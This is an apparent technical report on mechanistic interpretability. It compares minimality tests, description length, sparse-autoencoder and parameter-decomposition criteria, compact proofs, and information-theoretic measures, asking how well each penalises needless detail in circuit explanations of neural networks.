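Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality and give algorithms that guarantee some of them. Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

The network combines all six components with ⊕ ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when its two inputs differ. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂.

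| Kind of minimality | Requirement, besides faithfulness | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

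In the second row, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing only one breaks the circuit but removing both does no harm. A test that removes one component at a time can't detect such a pair.

Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, a procedure that goes through the components once and drops each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful is certain to end with a subset-minimal circuit. Ordinary measures of faithfulness need not be monotonic. Shi and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the indirect object circuit went up and down as they removed more edges, and they connect this with the negative name movers.

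Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by making faithfulness more demanding. The circuit must match the network, within a tolerance, for every input in a continuous region and for every value the knocked-out components could take on inputs from a region at least as large. They also need any combination of those values to be possible. Software for verifying neural networks can prove such claims for small image classifiers. The table shows the results when they required only the first condition, agreement across a region of inputs.

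| Images | Components | Size, checked on samples | Share that hold across the region | Size, with proof | Time, with proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Everyday objects | filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway views | filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Checking on samples took less than a second. The proven circuits are slightly larger, which suggests that some components looked unnecessary only because the samples didn't include the inputs on which those components matter. The components were whole convolutional filters in three of the four tasks, and any guarantee of minimality is relative to that choice.

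### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

Faster software won't entirely remove the difficulty of proofs for larger networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit only has to work for one known input. No known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to work for all inputs, and it remains hard for shallow networks. Finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also intractable in the senses they study.

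Quasi-minimal circuits take few checks to find. If components are added one by one to an empty circuit, at least one addition must turn failure into success, because the empty circuit fails and the complete network succeeds. A binary search over the sequence of additions can find such a point in about 20 checks for a million components. The resulting circuit contains at least one indispensable component, but it may also contain any number of useless ones.

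Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems in general. They think this is one reason published circuits often contain unnecessary parts. Their results are worst-case, so a trained network might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against this.

Even confirming that one part is unnecessary can be difficult. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves that checking whether a single input can be removed from a fixed system is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact circuit. The check is hard because the remaining inputs must determine the right response in every permitted case. In a digit classifier that reads 16 blocks of an image, 11 blocks are enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out inputs. If all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations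 of block values are possible, the classifier needs 15 blocks.

### Necessary components with too many values

All these tests remove things. A component that passes stays in the explanation with every value it can take.

Knocking out a component by replacing its value with a constant treats all of its values as one. If this does no harm, the researcher can drop the component, which is the simplest case of marginalisation because the component has no influence to pass on. But there are usually many groupings between keeping every value separate and merging them all. The four colours in Sophie's world can be grouped in 14 ways that are coarser than the full list. The coarseness condition covers all 14, while a knockout tests only the one that merges all four colours.

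The small matching network contains a circuit that passes the minimality tests despite having superfluous detail. The network's first inner layer has units h₁ and h₂ for the first pair of digits and h₃ and h₄ for the second. Setting h₁ to zero makes the first pair look like a match whenever it is 1, 0, which changes the answer for 4 of the 16 inputs. Zeroing any of the other three units has the same effect for its own kind of mismatch, and removing any group of these units also changes some answers. Among circuits that differ only in which first-layer units they keep, the one with all four is therefore minimal in every sense that Hadad and colleagues define. Yet it still distinguishes "first digit larger" from "second digit larger", a distinction that makes no difference to the answer.

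Counting components can even favour the finer description. Imagine a network that packs all four digits into one unit with the value

8x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄,

and works out the answer from this number. Its first-layer circuit has a single component, so no faithful circuit could be smaller. But that component has 16 values, whereas the four units of the matching network have only nine combinations between them, and two values would be enough to determine the answer.

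The subset-minimal pair v₂ and v₄ in the "exclusive or" example has a similar fault. The pair's four combinations of values record x₁ as well as x₂, although x₁ does not affect the output.

In a language model the surplus may be much larger, since each attention head in GPT-2 small computes a vector of 64 numbers at every position. Knocking out the head shows whether the vector matters, but not which of its distinctions do. Wang and colleagues investigated this separately for the four heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and measured the logit difference:

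| What the replaced outputs indicate | Logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| original name, original position | 3.55 |
| random name, original position | 2.45 |
| original name, position reversed | −0.99 |
| random name, position reversed | −1.96 |

Both the name and the position matter, but the position matters more. In another swap, the researchers took the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which shifted every name but kept the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name the same. The logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57. This suggests that the heads convey relative position, and that an explanation which assigned them a separate value for each absolute position would be too fine. The researchers found this value merge by swapping outputs between inputs, and the heads' minimality scores would be the same if they had missed it.

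*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) assigns each edge a real number instead of making the usual choice to keep or remove it, and calls the result a soft circuit. An edge's weight still doesn't indicate which of the values passing along it are interchangeable.

### Do sparse features solve the problem?

One could reply that heads and filters are the wrong components. Wang and colleagues note that their circuits are coarser than circuits whose nodes are features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that is meant to stand for one property, and researchers can look for features with a sparse autoencoder. If every property has its own node, a test that removes nodes also removes distinctions.

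This helps in some cases. The benchmark's size measure already counts an edge in proportion to how many of a component's neurons the circuit keeps. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that a faithful circuit with very few nodes sometimes requires finer nodes, as in the indirect object task. A minimality test can remove an irrelevant part of a head's vector if that part has its own node.

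How much it helps depends on which features the researcher starts with. Suppose a network represents Sophie's four colours with activations built from five independent directions, r, s, c, g and b:

scarlet = r + s, crimson = r + c, green = g, blue = b.

The network pecks if r is present. A researcher can describe these activations exactly with either of two sets of features.

| Features | Average number active | Features a minimal circuit keeps | Distinctions that remain |
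| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red (r), two shade features (s, c), green, blue | 1.5 | red | red / not red |
| scarlet (r + s), crimson (r + c), green, blue | 1 | scarlet, crimson | scarlet / crimson / neither |

With the first set, removing everything except red leaves the proportional variable. With the second, removing the scarlet feature stops the network pecking at scarlet, and removing the crimson feature does the same for crimson. Both features are therefore necessary, and the minimal circuit needlessly distinguishes scarlet from crimson. The second set is also sparser and has fewer features in total, so training an autoencoder for sparsity could steer it towards the description whose minimal circuit is too fine-grained.

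Simas gives a more general reason why removal can't replace merging. Suppose a system responds the same way to counts of 1 and 3 but differently to a count of 2. One can treat 3 as 1 without changing any response, but one can't discard the count. Now split the count into one compulsory step and two optional ones, and treat each optional step as a binary feature. The system gives response A if neither or both of the optional steps occur, and B if only one does. Each optional step affects the response, so neither can be removed, even though taking both has the same effect as taking neither.

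Removing a binary feature merges only states that are otherwise identical. It therefore cannot merge 00 with 11, or (1, 0) with (0, 1) in the matching network, because each pair differs in two features. The units h₁ and h₂ already look like sparse features, since each is active on only a quarter of the inputs and stands for one recognisable property. Removing h₁ would merge (1, 0) with (0, 0), which have different effects.

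The same limit applies to sparse edges. If a later component depends only on whether a feature is above some threshold, the edge between them is necessary, but most differences in the feature's strength have no effect on the component. To find the differences that have no effect, a researcher has to replace active values of the feature with other active values and check whether the answer ever changes.

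## Do description length and compact proofs favour coarser explanations?

A minimality test counts a component once, however many values it can take. Counting bits is different, because specifying one of sixteen values takes more bits than specifying one of two. The minimum description length principle tells a researcher to prefer the explanation that lets her describe her data in the fewest bits. Compact proofs rest on a related idea, that a good explanation of a network should shorten the proof that it performs well. Either could supply the penalty for needless detail that fidelity scores lack. (As before, calculations without a named source are constructed illustrations.)

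### The two-part code

Suppose Alice knows how a network answers every input on a list, and Bob knows only the inputs. She sends him an explanation and then whatever he needs to correct its mistakes. The total length is

L(explanation) + L(answers, given the explanation).

If the explanation gives an answer probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits. An answer that Bob can predict with certainty takes no bits, and one as unpredictable as a coin toss takes one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the first part as a complexity penalty, because parameters that take more bits to describe must save correspondingly more bits in the second part.

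Description length seems to tell us how to weigh detail against error, which the measures of lost fidelity did not specify. Alice should add a distinction to her explanation exactly when it takes fewer bits to state than the corrections it makes unnecessary.

### Three versions of one variable

The two-valued, three-valued and four-valued versions of B₁ in the small matching network all predict every swap correctly. Bob needs no corrections for any of them, so their code lengths can differ only in the first part of the code.

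Suppose Alice writes each rule as a lookup table, and let k be the number of values of B₁. One table gives the value of B₁ for each of the four settings of the first pair, which takes 4 log₂ k bits. A second table gives the answer for each combination of B₁ and the two-valued B₂, which takes 2k bits. The table for B₂ is the same in every version, so we can omit it.

| What B₁ records | Values | Bits to compute it | Bits to use it | Total |
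| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| same / different | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| same / first larger / second larger | 3 | 6.3 | 6 | 12.3 |
| the exact first pair | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Unlike IIA, description length ranks them by grain and puts the proportional variable first, because each idle value makes both tables longer.

With enough data, the second part of the code also stops the variable from becoming too coarse. A one-valued B₁ needs tables of only 2 bits, but it leaves the outcome of each swap as uncertain as a coin toss, which adds 1 bit per swap. Its total is 258 bits over all 256 swaps. Over five swaps it would be 7 bits, less than the 8 bits for "same" and "different".

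### The choice of language

Now suppose that Alice and Bob share a language in which an instruction to copy an input takes no bits. The four-valued B₁ copies the first pair, so Alice no longer needs the first table and the total falls from 16 bits to 8. The two-valued version also takes 8 bits, while the three-valued version still takes 12.3. The penalty on fine grain therefore depends on the coding language, and in this language it doesn't rise steadily with the number of values.

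Two and four values tie only because the network is so small. Suppose the first pair has n settings and the rest of the input matters in m different ways, or contexts. Copying the pair takes nm bits, since the table for using it needs a row for every setting in every context. A two-valued variable takes n + 2m bits. With n = 4 and m = 2, both take 8 bits. With 100 settings and the same two contexts, copying takes 200 bits and the two-valued variable takes 104. Alice states once which settings belong together, and this saves bits in every context where a later rule uses the grouping.

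Changing how Alice refers to her hypotheses can also change the result. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a code that uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the k-th item in a list. The first hypothesis takes 1 bit and the fourth takes 5, so whoever writes the list favours the hypotheses they put first.

The choice of language has a limited effect. A universal two-part code can express any pattern that a computer could compute, and according to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), the shortest totals under any two such codes differ by at most a constant, whatever the data. Changing the code is therefore unlikely to change which explanation is shorter when one saves a million bits. But the bound doesn't help Alice choose between 8 bits and 12.3, since the constant may be much larger than the difference.

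### Errors with a pattern

Description length does better than IIA on one problem from earlier in the report. With unit h₄ stuck at 0, the ordinary matching algorithm has an IIA of 75 per cent, and would have the same IIA if its failures were scattered at random.

Alice's message is very different in the two cases. To describe the fault, she only has to say which of the second pair's four settings causes the failures, and this takes 2 bits. If the failures are scattered, each swap costs

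−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits,

or about 208 bits for all 256 swaps.

But when the algorithms are written as lookup tables, the one with the exception is, strangely, no more complicated than the one without. The table for B₂ has four one-bit entries, so it takes 4 bits whether the entry for 0, 1 is "different" or "same". The regular rule is simpler only in a language that has a short expression for "the two digits match".

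### Describing activations with features

Researchers have applied description length to the features that sparse autoencoders find. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a way for Alice to send Bob a network's activations. For each token (a word or part of a word), she tells him which features are active and how strongly, and he rebuilds the activations from a dictionary of features that she sent beforehand. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

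L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The logarithm is the cost of saying which feature is meant. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features, but each of them then takes more bits to name. Here are three ways to describe an inner layer of GPT-2:

| Description | Active features | Size of dictionary | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| raw activations | all 768 units | none needed | 5,376 |
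| published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| a separate feature for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

The last figure follows from the formula, but the paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder's reconstruction captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the others are exact.

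They also trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The smallest dictionaries had many features active at once, and these looked like small pieces of a digit or shapeless patterns. The features in the largest dictionaries looked like complete digits copied from the data. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features were strokes and line segments that several digits could share. Minimising the number of active features would have favoured the complete digits, which are the finest-grained.

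### When splitting a feature saves bits

Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several more specific ones. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. A dictionary can have one feature for each property, or it can have three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. A feature that is active on a share p of inputs costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

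bits per input, if Alice only has to say whether it is active.

| How often A and B occur together | Bits with two features | Bits with three features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of inputs, as expected by chance | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so selecting for sparsity alone would favour it in both rows. Minimising description length favours it only when the properties occur together often enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that minimising description length can limit undesirable splitting.

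The number of bits does not depend on what the features do, including whether A and B together affect the network's output differently from either alone. The criterion can therefore favour a split that makes no difference to the output and reject one that does.

Sophie's world illustrates this. In the last section, the network for four equally frequent colours could have separate features for scarlet and crimson or a shared feature for red. Ayonrinde and colleagues also propose hierarchical features, where Alice mentions a "child" feature only when its "parent" is active. With red as the parent and scarlet as its child, the comparison looks like this:

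| Features, besides green and blue | Active features per target | Bits per target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red, and one feature for each of its two shades | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| scarlet, crimson | 1 | 3.25 |
| red, and scarlet as its child | 1.25 | 3.12 |

Without hierarchical coding, the description with separate features for scarlet and crimson is shorter, although its minimal circuit includes an unnecessary distinction between the two shades. With hierarchical coding, the shortest description has a feature for red. That feature alone is enough to predict the pecking, but Alice still has to send the shade because Bob needs it to rebuild the activations.

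Alice could leave out the shade if Bob only needed activations that produce the right behaviour. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for this by letting researchers set the tolerance either on the reconstruction itself or on how much it changes the model's loss. If only pecking matters, Alice can send "red" or "not red" for 1 bit per target, whereas separate features for scarlet and crimson would take 1.62 bits, so description length favours the proportional variable. Which variable it favours depends on what Bob must be able to recover, much as proportionality depends on the chosen effect.

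The shortest message might be impossible to understand, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, which means that someone can understand a set of features by understanding each one separately. This rules out non-linear decoders, whose features can interact in ways that a reader would have to disentangle.

### Describing the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, and the weights are what performs it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply description length to weights. They divide a network's weights into components that add up to the original, and they look for a division in which each input needs only a few simple components. The ideal cost for one input is

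sum over the components in use of ( log₂ C + α × rank ),

where C is the total number of components. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to, so a rank-one component reads one direction and writes one direction. The constant α is the number of bits per unit of rank.

If two rank-one components are always active together, describing them separately takes 2 log₂ C + 2α bits, while describing them as one component takes log₂ C + 2α bits, because it uses one label instead of two. If they are often active separately, merging them wastes bits, because the description of every input that uses only one of them must then include both.

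The researcher chooses α, which controls the grain of the result. When α is 0, rank adds nothing to the description length, and all components merge into the complete network. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one. A description-length criterion can therefore select the network itself, which exact abstraction also accepts, as the best explanation unless the researcher gives enough weight to the contents of each component.

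Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors, but their method was sensitive to its settings and required too much computation for larger models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced random masks, which switch components partly or wholly off to find which ones are needed for a given input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then added an adversary that looks for the most damaging combination of components to switch off.

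Without the adversary, a short description for each input can be worthless as a description of the network. A researcher could invent a separate component for every input in the data and give it whatever weights produce the right answer there. Each input would then need only one component, and a final component could make the total equal the original weights. The result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. This division fails once the answer must stay right when any combination of the supposedly unneeded components is switched off, because leaving some of the other invented components on would disturb the answer.

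Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to activations and back, into rank-one subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Running the model with only those that mattered raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training computation. Running it with the full set of subcomponents gave a loss of 2.72. The adversary could still do severe damage if given more time to search.

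### A simplicity penalty that favours a needless distinction

Bushnaq and colleagues found that rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity, because one rank-one subcomponent can contain two unrelated computations that the network uses on different inputs. They therefore penalise subcomponents that matter too often. If a subcomponent matters at s positions, the penalty is proportional to

s × log₂(1 + s),

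which is larger for one subcomponent that matters half the time than for two that each matter a quarter of the time.

This penalty can break up a proportional grouping. In the small matching network, the weights from x₁ and x₂ are (1, −1) for unit h₁ and (−1, 1) for unit h₂. These differ only in sign, so a single rank-one subcomponent can supply both. That subcomponent matters exactly when the first pair mismatches, which is when B₁ has the value "different". This happens on 8 of the 16 inputs, giving a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4. With a separate subcomponent for each unit, each matters on 4 inputs, and the two penalties total 8 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6. The penalty is therefore lower for the split, although the two kinds of mismatch have the same effect on the answer.

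The researchers can merge subcomponents again afterwards. They group them with a cost much like the one from Braun and colleagues. For two that matter equally often, merging shortens the description approximately when

α < c/(1 − c) × ½ log₂ k,

where k is the number of groups and c is the chance that one matters when the other does. With 10,000 groups, this allows a merge at c = ½ if α is below about 6.6, and at c = 0.9 if α is below about 60. The subcomponents for h₁ and h₂ never matter on the same input, so c is 0 and no positive α would reunite them. The rule groups parts that the network uses at the same time, whereas a proportional variable groups states that have the same effect.

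Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, and as a proxy they minimise the length of a description of the weights. They have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and regard finding one as an open problem.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Checking that a network performs well also takes work, and an explanation can reduce it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a number b. They prove that, for any weights,

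b ≤ the network's true average accuracy.

The proof is scored on its length, which is essentially the amount of computation the program needs, and its tightness, which is the proven lower bound b divided by the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight but very long proof. A proof that accuracy is at least 0 requires no computation but is useless.

The small matching network shows how a coarse variable can shorten a proof. Brute force takes 16 runs. A prover who uses only "same" and "different" first checks the four settings of each pair, 8 checks in all, to confirm that d₁ and d₂ each depend only on whether their pair matches. She then checks the answer for the four combinations of d₁ and d₂, which brings the total to 12. If she keeps the two kinds of mismatch separate in both pairs, she has nine combinations to check instead of four, and the total is 17,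 one more than brute force.

The saving grows as the network gets larger. If each pair had 100 settings, brute force would take 10,000 runs, while the proof with two-valued variables would take only 204 checks.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 small transformers, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer and one attention head. They found that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows some of these strategies, with averages over the 151 models.

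| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| sub-cubic, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| sub-cubic, attention simplified | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column shows how many numbers a researcher would still need to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. This count was lower for proofs that used more of the explanation.

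Brute force checks all 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof separates the three routes by which a number can affect the output and considers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on every such simpler sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and takes any other number from the original. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

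The sub-cubic proofs also group values. If the third number is far enough below the largest, they assume it has the worst effect any such number could have and check that the model still succeeds. This value merge violates determinacy because the merged numbers have slightly different effects. The violation loosens the proof's guarantee, much as it would increase a worst-case measure of error.

The averaging in the table reduces this loss. When two quantities depend on the same number, a simple proof assumes the worst case for each separately, even if no single number produces both. The improved version adds the average of one quantity to the other and assumes the worst case only for the differences from that average, which doubles the guarantee.

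### Small errors that add up

The guarantee weakens because the proof must cover the case where the explanation's errors combine in the most harmful way. The attention pattern depends almost entirely on one direction, which is about 620 times as strong as the next, so treating it as a single direction causes little error. But several matrices produce this pattern together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

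A sum of errors shows how this can happen. If 100 independent errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their total is typically about 1. A prover who knows nothing about the signs has to allow for a total of 10. To rule out a total that large, she would have to examine the errors in detail, which would make the proof longer again.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, proof length could rise sharply for larger networks even when a simple account of the main mechanism is correct. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with well-founded estimates of typical behaviour.

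They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees for proofs of the same length. The guarantees were better for models whose attention pattern was closer to a single direction, but even for the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation of a model, however researchers found it.

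### Who pays for the map?

Each of these criteria counts some of the work and leaves the rest out, which decides where needless detail can hide.

| Criterion | What makes it longer | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two-part code for an algorithm | the algorithm's rules and its wrong predictions | the map from activations to values, unless the researcher adds it |
| code length of features | naming the active features and their strengths | the dictionary, and what later layers do with the features |
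| code length of weight components | the components that each input needs | how those components interact to produce the answer |
| compact proof | the computation needed to check the network | the effort of finding and understanding the explanation |

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length because Alice sends it only once, so its share of the total shrinks as she sends more activations. The dictionary's length may still matter to a person who has to read all 25,000 entries.

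In the pecking network with the context bit, most of the coarser algorithm's advantage depends on leaving the map out of the description length. The network has only five inputs, because none combines crimson with a bit of 1, and these give 25 swaps. Using a special dictionary for crimson, the algorithm with red / not red matched all of them. Its lookup tables take 5 bits, against 10.8 for the algorithm that keeps scarlet and crimson apart. But Alice also has to tell Bob that the dictionary sends crimson with a bit of 1 to scarlet with a bit of 1. Counting crimson with a bit of 1, which arises only through a swap, there are six combinations of colour and bit, so naming two of them takes 2 log₂ 6 ≈ 5.2 bits and brings her total to 10.2. The coarser algorithm's advantage falls from 5.8 bits to 0.6, which is small enough that another language could reverse it.

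Compact proofs are harder to cheat in this way because they are about the network's actual weights. A map with a separate entry for every possible swap would not help a prover who had to check each entry.

### Short descriptions with many values

Description length favours coarse variables most clearly when the rules are written as tables. A formula can be short even when its variables have many values. For example, a table of answers for a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 would take about 87,000 bits, but the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" is short. Each input has 113 values, and merging any two would cause errors because they lead to different answers. Each input variable is therefore both fine-grained and proportional, and a penalty on the number of values would wrongly count against it.

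The attention head in the models that find the largest number similarly distinguishes all 64 numbers, but one rule relates a number's size to the attention it receives. Treating the pattern as a single direction simplifies the proof without merging any of the 64 values.

When a rule is regular, description length can also favour a needlessly fine variable over the proportional one. In an earlier example, a network computed whether the total of three digits was even, and it stored only the parity of the first two. An algorithm that stores their sum instead also had perfect IIA. With lookup tables, the sum takes 615 bits and the parity 120. But if the language has one instruction for adding two numbers and another for taking a number's parity, the algorithm with the sum takes three instructions (add, add, take the parity). Storing only the parity of the first two digits requires an extra parity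 instruction between the two additions, so the proportional variable has the longer description.

Including the map would expose the mistake, because the network's two stored states can't be translated into 19 different sums. Checking the network case by case would also favour parity. Both explanations require 100 checks for the first two digits, but parity then leaves 2 × 10 combinations with the third digit to check, while the sum leaves 19 × 10.

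## Is the coarsest faithful algorithm the proportionate one?

Description length penalises needless detail only indirectly, and in the parity example it could favour the wrong variable. A researcher could instead write the coarseness condition into her definition. She would call an algorithm proportionate if it is an exact abstraction of the network and no further value merge leaves it exact. For the small matching network, this rule accepts the algorithm in which B₁ records "same" or "different" and rejects the one that also records which digit was larger. (As before, calculations without a named source are constructed illustrations.)

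Choosing the coarsest faithful algorithm satisfies proportionality when there is one variable and one effect, but for a whole algorithm the result depends on what else the researcher may simplify.

### The merge test

The rule suggests a simple procedure:

1. She picks two values of a variable and treats them as one.
2. She gives the merged value whichever predictions fit the network best.
3. She repeats the interchange interventions and keeps the merge if the score hasn't fallen.
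4. She continues until every remaining merge would lower the score.

The three-valued B₁ allows three merges:

| Values merged | Swaps that match, out of 256 |
| --- | --- |
| "first larger" and "second larger" | 256 |
| "same" and "first larger" | 192 |
| "same" and "second larger" | 192 |

She keeps the first merge, which leaves "same" and "different". Merging those two would reduce the matches to 128, so she stops there.

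In the parity example, where an algorithm stored the sum of two digits although only its parity mattered, the sum has 19 possible values, so there are 171 ways to merge two of them. Of these merges, 81 join two even sums or two odd sums and do not reduce fidelity. After 17 such merges, in any order, only "even" and "odd" remain.

In an algorithm with several steps, she should merge values starting from the output and working backwards. Suppose the fine-grained B₁ has three values, which it copies from a variable A. If she merges two values of A first, A no longer determines B₁, so A seems to need all three values. If she merges the corresponding values of B₁ first, she can then merge the two values of A and A will still determine B₁.

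A drop in IIA can be too small to notice. When bases and sources are drawn independently, merging two values lowers IIA by

(share of sources with the rarer value) × (share of bases on which the two values differ in effect).

If the rarer value occurs in 1 per cent of sources and the difference matters on 5 per cent of bases, IIA falls by 0.05 percentage points. A thousand random swaps would produce an average of only 0.5 such failures. A better test is to take one source with each of the two values, put each into the same base in turn, and compare the network's answers. The answers will differ in 5 per cent of comparisons, so a thousand comparisons will almost certainly reveal the difference.

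### Measuring the surplus in bits

The merge test shows whether a variable has needless values. A measure from information theory also shows how much needless detail they carry.

The entropy H of a variable is the average number of bits it takes to report its value. If all 16 inputs to the matching network are equally likely, the two-valued B₁ has an entropy of 1 bit, the three-valued version 1.5 bits and the four-valued version 2 bits.

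To see how much of this matters, take an activation and list the network's answers when a researcher puts it into each possible base. Call this list the activation's response pattern, R. The units h₁ and h₂ have only two response patterns, one for a match and one for a mismatch. Both are equally common, so H(R) is 1 bit. For a variable V, we can then calculate two quantities:

- **missing information**, H(R | V): how much uncertainty about the response pattern remains for someone who knows V
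- **surplus information**, H(V | R): how much uncertainty about V remains for someone who knows the response pattern

Missing information is zero exactly when V is determinate, and surplus information is zero exactly when no two of its values have the same effect. (Both statements ignore states that never occur.)

| What B₁ records | Entropy | Missing | Surplus | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
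| nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| same / different | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| same / first larger / second larger | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| the exact first pair | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| the entire input | 4 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

IIA falls when information is missing but is unaffected by the surplus. Unlike description length, the surplus doesn't depend on the language used to write the rules. If the two digits in the parity example are random, then however short the instruction for adding them is, their sum carries about 4.03 bits, of which 3.03 are surplus.

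Using the network's answer instead of the response pattern would make every version in the table appear useless. The second pair matches half the time, so B₁ on its own gives no information about the answer.

Considering one base at a time doesn't work either. Suppose a variable has three equally common values, and the answers in two contexts are yes and yes for the first value, yes and no for the second, and no and no for the third. Any two values give different answers in at least one context, so no two can be merged without losing a distinction that matters. But in each context the variable conveys only 0.92 bits about the answer, while its entropy is 1.58 bits. The apparent surplus of 0.67 bits consists of distinctions that matter in the other context.

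### Existing measures of specificity and proportionality

Philosophers of biology developed related measures to say how finely a cause controls its effect. DNA, for example, seems to be a more specific cause of an organism's development than the cellular machinery around it, because different changes to the DNA lead to different outcomes. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure based on mutual information. As Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, set it out, it is

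I(E; C) = H(E) − H(E | C),

where interventions set the value of the cause C. This is how much someone learns about the effect, on average, from learning how the cause was set.

With the response pattern as the effect, the measure is 1 bit for every version of B₁ except the one-valued one. It falls when information is missing but, like IIA, doesn't change when there is surplus detail. Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz (2017) later proposed a measure specifically for proportionality. According to Kinney and Lombrozo's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, this measure too is the average information that interventions on the cause transmit about the effect. If so, it can't be higher for the two-valued B₁ than for the finer versions either.

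A measure needs a term for the cause's own entropy before it can penalise surplus. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, provides one. His measure is

VI(E; C) = H(E | C) + H(C | E),

which, applied to response patterns, is the sum of the missing and surplus columns. It is zero when each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect and vice versa. Gebharter and Eronen divide mutual information by the joint entropy of cause and effect:

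PROP(E; C) = I(E; C) / H(E, C).

PROP equals 1 for the two-valued B₁, 0.67 for the three-valued version, 0.5 for the exact pair, 0.25 for the entire input and 0 for the one-valued B₁. It therefore ranks all five correctly, which no fidelity score does.

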